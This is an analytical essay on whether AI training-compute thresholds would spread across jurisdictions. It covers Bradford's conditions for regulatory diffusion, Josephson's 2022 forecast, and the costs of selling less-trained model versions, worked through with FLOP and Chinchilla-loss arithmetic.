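# Would rules keyed to AI training compute spread across borders? Thresholds, separate model versions and public demand

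## What a compute threshold is and how one place's rules reach another

A compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on how much computation a developer uses to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Developers whose models exceed it have extra duties, such as notifying a regulator, testing for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations, and California's is ten times higher, at 10^26.

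The companies that train models on this scale sell them in many countries, so a rule made in one place can affect others. A company may decide to follow the rule everywhere, or another government may pass a similar one. Both are forms of regulatory diffusion. In 2022, before either threshold existed, Henry Josephson estimated in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* that a hypothetical Californian rule of this kind had about a 20% chance of spreading through the market.

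### Counting the arithmetic

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs. Each step of arithmetic this takes, such as one multiplication, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

FLOP, the total number of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which has a rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second and performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A training compute threshold applies to the total, so a developer cannot stay under it by training the same model more slowly or on fewer chips.

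For language models there is a standard shortcut:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Running a token through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the formula to a range of openly available models. For models known as mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any given token, N includes only the active parameters.

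Meta published both numbers for its model Llama 3.1 405B. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same total, which is almost four times a 10^25 threshold and well under a 10^26 one. At the A100's rated speed, training would take about 200,000 of those chips a week. A small model can be trained on far more text and still fall well below either threshold. *UberWeb*'s table lists Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, at about 1.7 × 10^24.

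When Heim and Koessler wrote, there was no standard way to measure training compute, though they thought the details mattered little while the largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year. They gave more attention to which stages of training should count. Developers usually follow the main run, called pre-training, with further rounds of adjustment such as fine-tuning. The explanatory preamble to the EU's AI Act counts these later rounds too, along with the computation used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count pre-training alone, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and partly because other firms repeatedly fine-tune the same model and would each have to recalculate the total.

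### A filter, with no limit on size

A compute threshold normally triggers additional requirements rather than a ban. EU law presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk" and places more obligations on its provider, but the provider may still train another model a hundred times larger. Heim and Koessler call such a threshold an initial filter. They point to a similar one in the EU's Digital Services Act, which subjects online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to closer scrutiny but does not cap their user numbers.

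Some proposals would cap training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international agreements on AI, four of which name thresholds. One would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, another above 10^25, and the other two above 10^27. Three of the four add a lower tier, at 10^22 or 10^25, where training would need a license or monitoring. The two strictest plans would have prohibited training Llama 3.1 405B. Any claim about what the public wants should distinguish caps from testing requirements, since a person can favor safety tests for the largest models without wanting to limit how large they get.

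### Why lawmakers chose compute

A legislator would ideally regulate models by how dangerous they are, but compute can be known earlier. Nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet, and nobody knows how many people will use it until after release. Developers plan N and D in advance because the run is expensive, so they can estimate total compute before training starts and calculate it before anyone outside the company uses the model.

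Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run at about $7 million and a 10^26 FLOP run at about $70 million, assuming a low rental price for chips and leaving out staff and the experiments before the final run. Even at these prices, a threshold would spare university groups and most start-ups. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the burden on the industry as a whole is also small, because only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs and each did so once or twice a year.

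Training compute is more loosely linked to capability. Researchers have found regularities, called scaling laws, in how a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises. Models with lower error tend to be better at practical tasks, and more capable models tend to have more potential for harm. None of these correlations is tight, and Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. They argue that a first sorting of models needs a measure that is easy to calculate, available early and hard to game, and that a developer who uses the same methods with less compute gets a weaker model. They conclude that compute can decide who must notify a regulator and test a model, but that the test results should decide most of what happens next.

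*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote for the state's governor, is less favorable to compute thresholds. It grants that compute can be measured early, but notes that text, image and other models need different amounts, that steadily improving training methods let developers do more with less, and that models increasingly use computation after training, while answering questions. A count of training FLOP also doesn't show how many people will use the model. The report concludes that thresholds, "if used at all", may work best as a first screen for developers who warrant a closer look, which is close to Heim and Koessler's position.

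In principle, an outsider such as the company that rents out the chips could check a developer's compute figure without seeing the model, but this advantage remains mostly theoretical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that existing rules rely on figures reported by developers, and that none of the jurisdictions it examined had an independent technical means of checking them.

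### Two routes across a border

In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, David Vogel, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, used the term "California Effect" for the idea that one jurisdiction's strict rules can lead others to tighten theirs. His main example was rules on car exhaust.

De jure diffusion happens when other governments put a similar rule into their own law. California's emission standards are an example. Los Angeles had severe smog, and federal law gave California special permission to set tighter standards than the rest of the country. According to Vogel, as quoted by Josephson, Congress raised the national standard to California's level in 1990, allowed California to set a stricter one again, and let other states choose either standard. Four years later, twelve eastern states asked to adopt California's new standards.

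De facto diffusion happens without a new law elsewhere, when a company follows a strict rule even where it does not apply because making one version for every market is more profitable than making two. *& the West*, a Stanford publication, reports that California and the dozen or so states that followed it made up about a third of US car sales, and that carmakers did not design separate vehicles for the rest, so California's rules became the national standard in practice. Manufacturers had already told Congress in 1967, when several states were preparing their own standards, that the nature of their production required a single national standard, according to the National Academies.

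The first route can lead to the second. Vogel recalled in an interview with Ma and Woods (2022), for *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S.*, that German carmakers, who sold many of their cars in California, pressed European authorities for rules as close as possible to California's. Anu Bradford, the Columbia law professor who named the European counterpart in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), explains the motive in *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version of that article. Exporters that have paid to meet a foreign standard would like their competitors at home to pay as well.

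Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, found this to be common for American and Californian rules but demonstrated for only one EU regulation, a scheme for environmental management and auditing. They describe three other ways a rule can enter foreign law: a government borrows it as a blueprint, international bodies adopt it, or the first jurisdiction makes it a condition of trade. They also note that borrowing is hard to tell from coincidence, since two governments facing the same problem may arrive at similar rules independently.

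California's influence is limited even in environmental policy. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, looked beyond cars to what each state's pollution controls cost between 1977 and 1994. They found that California played at best a minor role, and its immediate neighbors did not appear to follow it. A jurisdiction can therefore lead on one rule and have no followers on the next, so whether a rule spreads depends more on the conditions than on the jurisdiction's reputation.

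### Bradford's five conditions

Market size comes first, because a company will accept a costly rule only if leaving the market would cost more. The company's own sales in that market are what matter. An EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars had almost no effect on American manufacturers, who sold virtually no cars in Europe, while Korean and Japanese manufacturers with a strong European business adapted to it.

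The jurisdiction also needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish violators. Under EU data protection law, regulators can fine a company 4% of its global revenue, which is hard to treat as a routine expense. Bradford observed in 2014 that several Asian economies were growing fast but did not yet have institutions with this capacity, and she expected their influence over foreign firms to grow more slowly than their markets.

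The third condition is that the jurisdiction prefers strict standards. A company that sells one product in every market has to meet the strictest market's rules, so laxer rules don't spread this way. Until the 1980s the United States led in consumer and environmental protection, and European firms adjusted to its rules. Then the EU tightened its own rules, the United States did not keep up, and American firms adjusted to the EU's. Bradford traces the preference for strict standards to politics and ultimately to public opinion.

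The fourth condition is an inelastic target, meaning one that cannot escape the rule by moving. Consumers are the standard example because few people would emigrate to avoid a food safety regulation. Ship owners, by contrast, can avoid one country's rules by registering their vessels in another. Capital also moves easily, and Bradford expected a heavy European tax on financial transactions to drive trading elsewhere.

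With these four in place, a jurisdiction can make foreign companies obey its rules inside its own market. For companies to follow those rules elsewhere too, the product or conduct must be non-divisible, meaning the company cannot split it by market or would lose money by doing so. Sometimes the obstacle is legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, American approval made no difference, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Sometimes it is technical, as when Google could not reliably separate Europeans' data from everyone else's. Most often it is economic. Dow Chemical, for example, announced that it would make all its production comply with the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever the product was going.

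Genetically modified crops are harder to split between markets than they look. A farmer who grew one variety for Europe and another for home would have to keep them apart from planting onward, including in harvesting equipment, storage and shipping containers. Some American farmers have found it simpler to grow only what the EU has approved. DVDs are easy to split, and film distributors use region codes to sell different versions at different prices. Cars, the original example, have become easier to split. Bradford notes that manufacturers were meeting different regional emission standards with different technologies. She adds that a technical obstacle gives companies a reason to invent a way around it, so a product that is non-divisible today may not stay so.

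In Bradford's scheme, capacity, strictness and the choice of target are political decisions, but a legislature has little influence over market size or divisibility, meaning whether a company can sell different versions of its product in different markets. Josephson's two doubts about a compute rule are how much the public wants strict rules on model size, which is a political matter, and how cheaply a company could divide its product, which a legislature can do little to change.

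Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "forking" for splitting an AI product into separate versions for different markets. An early fork happens before or during the costly stages of development, as when a company has to gather new data and train a second model. A late fork happens after those stages, as when Tesla used a software update to cut back its Autopilot driver-assistance system in Europe but not elsewhere.

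## A hypothetical Californian rule: the 2022 forecast that it would not spread

Josephson wrote his forecast in August 2022, during a University of Chicago research fellowship on existential risk. He took the idea of forking from Siegmann and Anderljung, whose report had come out the same month, and used the five conditions to judge three laws that California might pass: one keyed to training data, one to training compute, and one modeled on the EU's draft AI Act. California interested him because winning over the state legislature is hard but easier than winning over Congress. If companies followed the Californian rule nationwide, its supporters would have a national policy after passing only a state law.

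His hypothetical rule would require any model that takes more than n FLOP to train to have safety features x, but he specifies neither n nor x. The closest he comes to indicating a scale is mentioning GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which took more than 8.64 × 10^22 FLOP to train by the figure he quotes. That is far below the thresholds that the EU and California later chose. Leaving x undefined makes the forecast hard to judge, because some safety features are much easier than others to include in one state and leave out in another.

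Josephson considers only de facto diffusion, and one of his examples is California's cancer warning. A 1986 ballot measure requires businesses to warn Californians about chemicals known to cause cancer or birth defects. A manufacturer that sells across the country can pull out of California, label only the goods going there, or label everything. Adding a labeling machine can be cheaper than running a second production line or guessing how many units will end up in California, and fines can reach $2,500 a day for each violation. As a result, people who have never been to California know its warnings. Josephson estimates a 20% chance that a compute rule would spread the same way.

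### Market size and enforcement

He counts market size in favor. In early 2022 California had 39 million people and an annual output of $3.6 trillion, both the most of any state, and few companies would give up that market. But most of his evidence on AI in particular concerns suppliers. Google, Meta and OpenAI have their headquarters in California, as did 39 of the 50 companies on a 2021 *Forbes* list of promising American AI firms. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and IBM together held 66% of the cloud computing market. None of these figures measures AI companies' sales to Californians, which are what they would lose by leaving. California has roughly an eighth of the American population, a much smaller share of the market than the bloc of states behind the car standards. Market size probably still counts in favor, since a developer would think hard before withdrawing from its home state, but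 less strongly than his evidence about suppliers implies.

On regulatory capacity, Josephson found no agency that would obviously enforce a compute rule. California's Department of Technology manages the state government's own computers. He would give the job to the state's Department of Justice or to a new body. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which voters created in 2020, was a recent precedent for a new body. Developers would report their training compute to a state official, confidentially if they wanted to keep it from competitors, and would face steep penalties for hiding it. A panel of experts would meet about every two years to adjust n as training methods improved.

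He scores this condition as favorable because California could build the capacity. He gives the same score to the data rule, where the agency already existed, so his "more likely" covers both existing capacity and capacity that could be built.

### Where a developer trains a model and where it sells it

Whether a company can escape the rule by moving depends on how the legislature drafts it. If the rule covers models built or trained in California, a developer could avoid it by moving that work out of the state. Engineers in San Francisco can send a training job over fiber-optic cable to a data center in Nevada, and Google was already set up to do so. Josephson found that Google listed no data centers in California but had two just over the border in Nevada and another in Oregon. Meta had none in California either. Amazon had one there out of twenty-five worldwide, and Microsoft had sites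 in Santa Clara and San Jose, but both companies could shift the work to other states. Researchers had also shown that a developer could spread one training run across data centers around the world, so the run would have no single location.

Developers could also avoid a rule based on where their offices are. Google and Meta have many offices outside California, and he thought OpenAI would leave San Francisco if moving cost less than complying. Such a rule might not protect Californians, since they could still use models trained outside the state.

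The alternative is a rule about sale, under which a model above n FLOP may not enter the Californian market without x, wherever its developer trained it. Training in a different data center would not change the number of operations, and the customers would still be in California. Josephson scores this version as inelastic. He grants that California has no power to regulate commerce between states and relies instead on its power to ban things it considers dangerous. He spends one sentence on this argument, which a company challenging the law in court would dispute at much greater length.

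Because the rule applies to sales in California, a developer cannot escape it by relocating. But the rule binds only what the developer offers there, so the developer may still be able to sell Californians a different product. Whether the rule spreads therefore depends on whether companies can offer separate versions.

### The two conditions that count against the rule

Josephson thought a company could offer Californians a snapshot of its model from before training crossed the compute threshold n, since developers save snapshots during training anyway. He added that the company might present the weaker performance as a sign of its commitment to safety. Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to sort customers by IP address or national app store, at a low and mostly fixed cost unless regulators punished honest mistakes severely.

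His other negative verdict is on the public's preference for strict rules. He had searched online for about an hour and found no serious discussion of regulating model size. He then looked for a more popular cause that might justify a compute rule. California has a long record of strict climate laws and training uses a great deal of electricity, so he considered regulating large models through their emissions. He dropped the idea when he found that Google already counted itself carbon-neutral, with the help of offsets, and that Google, Microsoft and Amazon had all promised to run on renewable power. A climate law would have required little beyond what these companies already planned.

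### Why the data rule got 80%

The rule on training data has the same form, requiring safety features x in any model trained on Californians' personal information. Josephson gave it about an 80% chance of spreading, and his judgments differ from those on the compute rule on two points.

| Condition | Rule on training data (about 80%) | Rule on training compute (about 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | Favorable: large markets in general and for data | Favorable: demand for new models |
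| Regulatory capacity | Favorable: a privacy agency exists | Favorable: the state could create an agency |
| Preference for strict rules | Favorable: voters have backed privacy law | Unfavorable: no sign of demand |
| Inelastic target | Favorable: large datasets include Californians wherever training happens | Favorable: moving does not change the FLOP count |
| Non-divisibility | Favorable: nobody can sort out Californians' data | Unfavorable: companies can offer a less-trained model |

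California's privacy law defines personal information broadly, as anything that someone could reasonably link, even indirectly, to a particular person or household. Language models learn from large amounts of text that includes such information. GPT-3's training data included nearly a trillion words from Common Crawl, a collection of scraped web pages, along with English Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had recommended. Web pages rarely state where their authors live, and even a location tag would not settle the matter, since a Californian may post while on vacation in Oregon. A developer therefore cannot be sure that a large dataset contains no Californians' information. Even if it could, a second version of the model would need its own dataset and training run, so the two versions would have to split very early in development.

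A company could escape the compute rule by telling its customers apart, which costs little, but to escape the data rule it would have to tell apart the people who wrote a trillion words of text.

This argument shows that nearly every large language model would fall under the rule, but not that customers outside California would get the safety features. If x were a filter on the model's answers, a company could switch it on only for users in California. The 80% figure therefore depends on one of two further assumptions. Either x is so integral to training that the company cannot remove it for other markets, or California can punish a company for selling a model without x in Texas because the model learned from Californians. Under the second assumption, the law itself would apply in Texas, so the company's compliance there would be compulsory rather than de facto diffusion.

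The evidence on public preference is better than for compute, but it has gaps. In 2020 Californians voted 56.2% to 43.8% for Proposition 24, which tightened the state's privacy law and set up the new agency. In his table, Josephson credits them with voting for privacy twice in five years, but he describes the other law, from 2018, as a compromise between technology companies and a popular movement that wanted more. He also concedes that voters might think it a stretch to use privacy law to make AI systems safe.

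He adds that earlier privacy laws have already spread from Europe and California. He says in a note that he could find no formal analysis of whether the Californian law had spread, and his citation for the European one is an unfilled placeholder. Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects*, also from 2022, provides some of the missing evidence, and most of it goes against the claim. Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from late November 2017 to October 2019, a period that includes the start of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation in 2018. Google and Facebook extended their new policies to users everywhere, but most American services did not. Many rewrote their policies but limited at least some of the new protections to Europeans, and only a small minority adopted compliant policies worldwide.

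Siegmann and Anderljung cite a more favorable figure, that 58% of popular websites offered Americans both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere. This can be consistent with Frankenreiter's result, because a site may give everyone those two rights and keep others for Europeans. Frankenreiter's result counts more against the precedent than against the data rule, because a website can usually tell whether a visitor is in Europe, while a language model's developer has no similar way to tell who wrote a blog post.

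### A Californian copy of the EU's law

The other 80% goes to a rule modeled on the AI Act, which was still a draft in 2022. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk. It would have prohibited a few, required checks before companies could sell high-risk systems, and imposed little more than a disclosure requirement on ordinary chatbots. Here Josephson adopts the conclusions of Siegmann and Anderljung, who expected companies to follow parts of the Act outside Europe. Medical devices were among their strongest cases. Manufacturers tend to make one device for the world, because much of the development cost goes into studies showing that it is safe and effective, and a second version could require repeating them. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the rules on border control, school admissions and credit scoring to spread little, because governments and regional firms already use their own systems for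 these. They also thought a chatbot's disclosure would be easy to confine to Europe, since it can be a single line of text.

A forecast about parts of a law is hard to turn into one number for the whole law. It is also unclear whether the 80% describes California's influence or the EU's. Josephson expected California to act after the EU and thought its law would reinforce any spread that had already begun. If device makers were already following the European rules everywhere by then, an identical Californian law would change little for them, and the EU would have caused most of the spread.

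### How much the percentages can bear

All three figures are Josephson's own judgment. He does not derive them from a model or from how often past rules spread, and he does not say when diffusion should have happened by or how much of it would count. Without that, a forecast can be hard to score. In the case of privacy law, two of the largest internet companies changed their policies worldwide and most of the others did not, so a forecast that the law would spread could be defended as right or wrong. Siegmann and Anderljung avoid this problem by treating diffusion as a matter of degree.

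He also doesn't weight the five conditions. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview about her theory, calls them "cumulative" and says that non-divisibility does "the most analytical work". If all five must hold, favorable verdicts on three of them are only weak support for a forecast that a rule will spread. Assuming the conditions are independent, an overall chance of 80% for the data rule requires about 96% for each condition, which is high for public preference given the doubts he raises about it. For the compute rule, three certain conditions and two at 45% would give 20%. He summarizes the theory more loosely, saying that the stronger each element is, the more likely the effect. On that reading, a strong condition can make up for a weak one, and the answer depends on weights he does not supply.

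Public preference is an odd factor to weigh in this forecast, which reads as the chance that a compute rule would spread once California had it. A lack of public demand mainly affects whether California would pass such a rule. Josephson gives two reasons why opinion might still matter afterwards: an unpopular rule is harder to enforce, and companies have less reason to comply if Californians are happy to buy products that break it. Both reasons concern compliance within California. In Siegmann and Anderljung's version of the condition, the rule only has to be stricter in some respect than the rules elsewhere. A Californian threshold passed in 2022, before the EU had one, could have met that condition regardless of public opinion. Without the public-preference condition, the case against diffusion depends on how easily a company can split its product into separate versions.

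The paper's conclusion words this point incorrectly. Josephson writes that diffusion depends on whether the rule "can be followed with early forking". Taken literally, almost any rule would qualify, because a company willing to pay can go back to the beginning and build a second model. The expense of early forking discourages a company from splitting its product only if the rule makes early forking necessary, since otherwise the company can use a cheaper late fork. Siegmann and Anderljung state the condition correctly when they list, among the common reasons for expecting no diffusion, that compliance "does not require early forking". Josephson's conclusion does not depend on the error, because his next sentence reasons from the observation that late forking "seems possible".

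But a late fork that is merely possible doesn't settle the matter either, because the company also has to gain from it. Siegmann and Anderljung set out the comparison for a company that has already decided to stay in the strict market. It will offer the compliant version elsewhere too if

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F₂ − D

All the terms refer to business outside the strict market. R₁ is the revenue from selling the compliant version there, and V₁ is the extra compliance cost that grows with those sales. R₂ and V₂ are the same quantities for a non-compliant version. F₂ is the fixed cost of meeting local rules with that version, and D is the cost of maintaining two products. The fixed cost of meeting the strict rule does not appear because the company has already paid it.

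A late fork makes D small, which helps the right-hand side, but it doesn't change the other terms, which depend on x. If x makes the model refuse many requests that customers elsewhere would pay for, R₁ falls well below R₂, and the company has a good reason to keep a second version. If x is instead a safety test that the developer runs once and that leaves the model unchanged, revenue is the same either way and V₁ is close to zero, so the company would gain nothing from a separate version, however cheaply it could make one. The same n could therefore produce a rule that stays in California or one that companies follow everywhere, and a single estimate of 20% has to cover both.

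The forecast also leaves out de jure diffusion. The ease of offering separate model versions matters much less there, because another legislature can copy a threshold whether or not companies find it convenient to apply the rule everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung thought company practice might well lead to federal AI law by way of the states. Several states would adopt similar rules, and companies that had to follow them would then lobby for a national one.

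## Selling a less-trained version: what an early or late split costs

Suppose a developer with customers in many countries plans to train a model above one market's compute threshold and wants to stay in that market. It could give all its customers a version that complies, add the required safeguards only where the law demands them, or, as Josephson expected, offer the regulated market a snapshot from before training crossed the threshold. The most profitable choice depends heavily on how much of the development work the company has to do twice.

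### Early and late forks

Siegmann and Anderljung divide AI product development into stages. A company settles on a design, collects or generates data, trains a model and often adapts it to a particular use. It then tests the result and offers it through an app or a similar interface. Two versions can split at any of these stages, after which the company does the remaining work for both.

Some requirements in the draft AI Act could have forced an early split. Developers of high-risk systems would have had to train them on representative data to prevent discrimination. A company whose data fell short might have had to collect more and retrain from scratch. Rules requiring systems to withstand attacks or handle situations unlike their training examples could also require new data or a different training method. A company that had paid for a new model and still wanted to sell the old one abroad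 would have to maintain both.

The second training run is only part of the cost of duplication. A developer of a large general model spreads the model's cost over many products and customers, and each additional customer adds little to that cost. Splitting the customers between two models weakens this advantage. It also divides the user data that helps the company improve its product.

Tesla split Autopilot into separate versions late in development, in response to a 2018 revision of the rules on driver assistance. A notice telling people that they are talking to a chatbot can be added even later because it changes only the interface. Showing it to everyone costs about as little as showing it in one market, so a company's choice may depend on its reputation. Siegmann and Anderljung saw a modest chance that such notices would spread because customers might come to see leaving them out as dishonest.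 California passed such a law in 2018, for sites with more than ten million American visitors a month, and some commentators expected it to spread. When Siegmann and Anderljung wrote, nobody had published a study of whether it did.

A separate version also costs less if other laws have already led the company to run a separate system for that market. China, India and Indonesia, for example, require companies to store or process certain data about residents inside the country.

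### When a second version pays

Siegmann and Anderljung's full comparison between one version and two has six terms, but two are enough to show how it works. Let G be the extra profit from selling an unregulated version abroad instead of the compliant one. Let F be the fixed cost of having that second version. Then the company sells

one version everywhere if F > G

two versions if F < G

In the longer notation, G is (R₂ − V₂) − (R₁ − V₁) and F is F₂ + D.

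Suppose a company would gain G = $100 million by selling a version without the safeguards abroad, since the safeguards cost money to run and block some requests that foreign customers would pay for. With the law and foreign demand held fixed, the company's choice depends on F, the cost of making that second version. If F is $20 million, the second version adds $80 million to profit, so the company sells both. If F is $1 billion, the second version would lose $900 million, so customers abroad get the safeguards too.

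Both values of F are realistic for a large model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assume a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour, and a utilization (the share of a chip's rated speed that the training run achieves) of 15% to 35% in pre-training. A run of 10^26 FLOP then costs between about $120 million and $560 million. That is well above Heim and Koessler's $70 million, partly because Denain and Wu were pricing runs on the H800, which has slower memory and connections than the otherwise similar H100. A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would cost $360 million to $1.7 billion. An F of $1 billion is therefore reasonable for an early fork that requires training such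 a model again, while an F of $20 million would have to mean a late fork.

A second model still costs much less than the first one did. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers, over slightly later periods. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A company that trains a second model by a recipe it already knows can skip most of that spending. If the law requires a different recipe, the company has to redo some of the experimenting, and F rises.

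G depends on how long the model stays on sale. A developer that replaces its flagship every few months has less time to earn G and pays F again for each generation. Siegmann and Anderljung likewise expect firms to choose a single version more often in industries that replace their products quickly.

G also depends on competition. A developer that is alone in selling a compliant model abroad may lose customers to competitors whose models lack the safeguards. If a few large companies dominate the market and all apply the same standard, none of them loses customers to the others by complying. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of the EU's code of conduct on hate speech, which Google and Facebook both applied worldwide.

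G can even be negative. Buyers in Australia and New Zealand treat the EU's CE safety mark as a sign of quality. Customers may also resent a double standard. Nestlé, for example, was criticized for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries. Siegmann and Anderljung thought AI companies were especially exposed to such criticism because the press watches them closely and their employees sometimes protest.

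### A snapshot at a third of the data

Whether a snapshot is good enough to sell depends partly on how much of the training data it has seen. A model with 5 × 10^11 parameters and 10^14 tokens of training data takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP to pre-train, by the 6 × N × D rule. Each token takes 3 × 10^12 FLOP, so the run reaches 10^26 FLOP after about 33 trillion tokens, a third of the data.

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues published a formula for how well a language model predicts text after a given amount of training. Researchers call it the Chinchilla formula, after the model the group trained with its help:

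L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. E is a floor that no amount of training removes. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little data. With the constants in the 2022 paper (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7, β = 0.28), the results are:

full model: 1.69 + 0.043 + 0.049 ≈ 1.78

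snapshot: 1.69 + 0.043 + 0.067 ≈ 1.80

The two have the same number of parameters, so only the last term differs. With a gap of 0.018, the snapshot assigns the correct next token a probability about 1.8% lower, on a geometric average. On this evidence, two-thirds of the computation improves prediction very little, and Josephson was right that a snapshot need not be inept.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated the formula's constants using 240 of the original data points, recovered from a published graph. It found that the first team's fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had added a noticeable bias. The new constants give a loss of 1.874 for the full model and 1.882 for the snapshot, a gap less than half as large as before. But the gap depends entirely on B and β, and the paper's standard error for B is more than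 half of B itself.

The example also lies far outside the range of the evidence. The original experiments used models of up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and the example has some 30 times the parameters and 200 times the data. *Skaling* (2026), which proposes an alternative formula, found that the Chinchilla formula's error on one large collection of training runs was about three times as large far beyond the fitted range as within it. The fitting method remains in wide use, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a paper on how different constants can fit the same runs almost equally well. The two loss figures indicate the size of the gap only roughly, and their third decimal place means little.

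Even an exact loss figure would be hard to translate into ability. Nearly 95% of the full model's loss is the floor E, which training cannot remove. Above that floor, the snapshot's loss is about 19% higher than the full model's with the 2022 constants and 14% higher with the revised ones. Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, most of it easy to predict, while a long task can fail at a single hard step. A model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time completes a hundred-step task in 61% of attempts, compared with 37% at 99% per step. Nobody can calculate these per-step rates from the loss, but they show how a difference that looks negligible on average can matter to a customer.

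### Finishing the snapshot

The Chinchilla formula describes models at the end of a training run, while a snapshot is taken partway through. The two differ mainly in the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the parameters. Developers keep it high for most of the run and then lower it towards zero so that the model settles. In the schedule that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the new standard for large-scale pre-training, the rate climbs over the first 1% to 5% of steps, then stays constant until it falls over the last 10% to 20%.

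Skipping that last stretch can raise a model's loss more than leaving out the data. In *IMU-1* (2026), a study of small language models, a model that never lowered its learning rate ended with a loss of 3.188, compared with 3.125 for one that lowered it over the last 20% of the run. Losses of models so different in size are not strictly comparable, but this gap of 0.063 is more than three times the one the 2022 formula gives between the full model and the snapshot. Lowering the rate over 10% of the run gave a loss of 3.234, worse than not lowering it at all, so a company cannot count on a shorter decay to work.

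The constant phase makes late forks easy to plan, because a developer can save the model at any point in it, give one copy its final decay and keep training the other. *Joint Flow-Matching Posteriors for Overlapping LISA Galactic Binaries* (2026) describes this procedure for a model that analyzes signals from pairs of stars. The program saves a full snapshot after every four passes through the data. To finish the snapshot from pass k, it resumes training there and immediately starts lowering the learning rate, ending the run at pass k/(1 − c), where c is the share of the run set aside for decay.

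If the decay takes 20% of the less-trained version's compute (c = 20%) and the total is 10^26 FLOP, the developer in the example has to split that version off at 8 × 10^25 FLOP, after about 27 trillion tokens. A snapshot taken at the threshold would be too late, because finishing it would push its compute over the limit. The decay uses the remaining 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which costs between $24 million and $112 million by Denain and Wu's formula. The full model doesn't need this separate decay, so the whole cost counts toward F.

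The finished snapshot is a base model, so it needs post-training before a company can sell it as an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes post-training as refining the base model for a specific application. Part of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Developers typically alternate between such techniques and tests until the model meets their specifications. Because the snapshot and the full model have different parameters, the company has to post-train each one.

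In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the cost of such a split for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers trained one base model with 32 billion parameters and split it into two products, one that follows instructions directly and one that reasons at length first.

| Stage of Olmo 3 32B | Chip-hours | Share of the base's chip-hours |
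|---|---|---|
| Shared base | 1,120,912 | 100% |
| Separate post-training, instruction version | 7,128 | 0.6% |
| Separate post-training, reasoning version | 96,561 | 8.6% |

At those shares, post-training the snapshot in the example would add between $1 million and $50 million. With the decay included, F is roughly $25 million to $160 million. That is far less than the cost of training the full model again, but it could exceed a G of $100 million.

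The table covers only the final runs. More than 91% of the chip-hours the Olmo team spent on each post-training stage went to experiments and failed attempts, so a version that needed its own recipe would take at least eleven times as many chip-hours as the final run. For the reasoning version, that would be about a million chip-hours, nearly as many as the shared base took. A developer that reuses the full model's recipe on the snapshot avoids most of this extra computing, provided the recipe suits a weaker model.

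### Post-training has grown

Olmo's developers used a small share of training compute for post-training, but the largest developers may now use a larger one. From 2018 to 2023, most progress came from larger pre-training runs. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a "massive shift" since then towards applying large amounts of reinforcement learning to an existing model. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the industry analysts SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o. If so, OpenAI spent about 18 months selling models that had split late from the same base, and customers treated them as new flagships.

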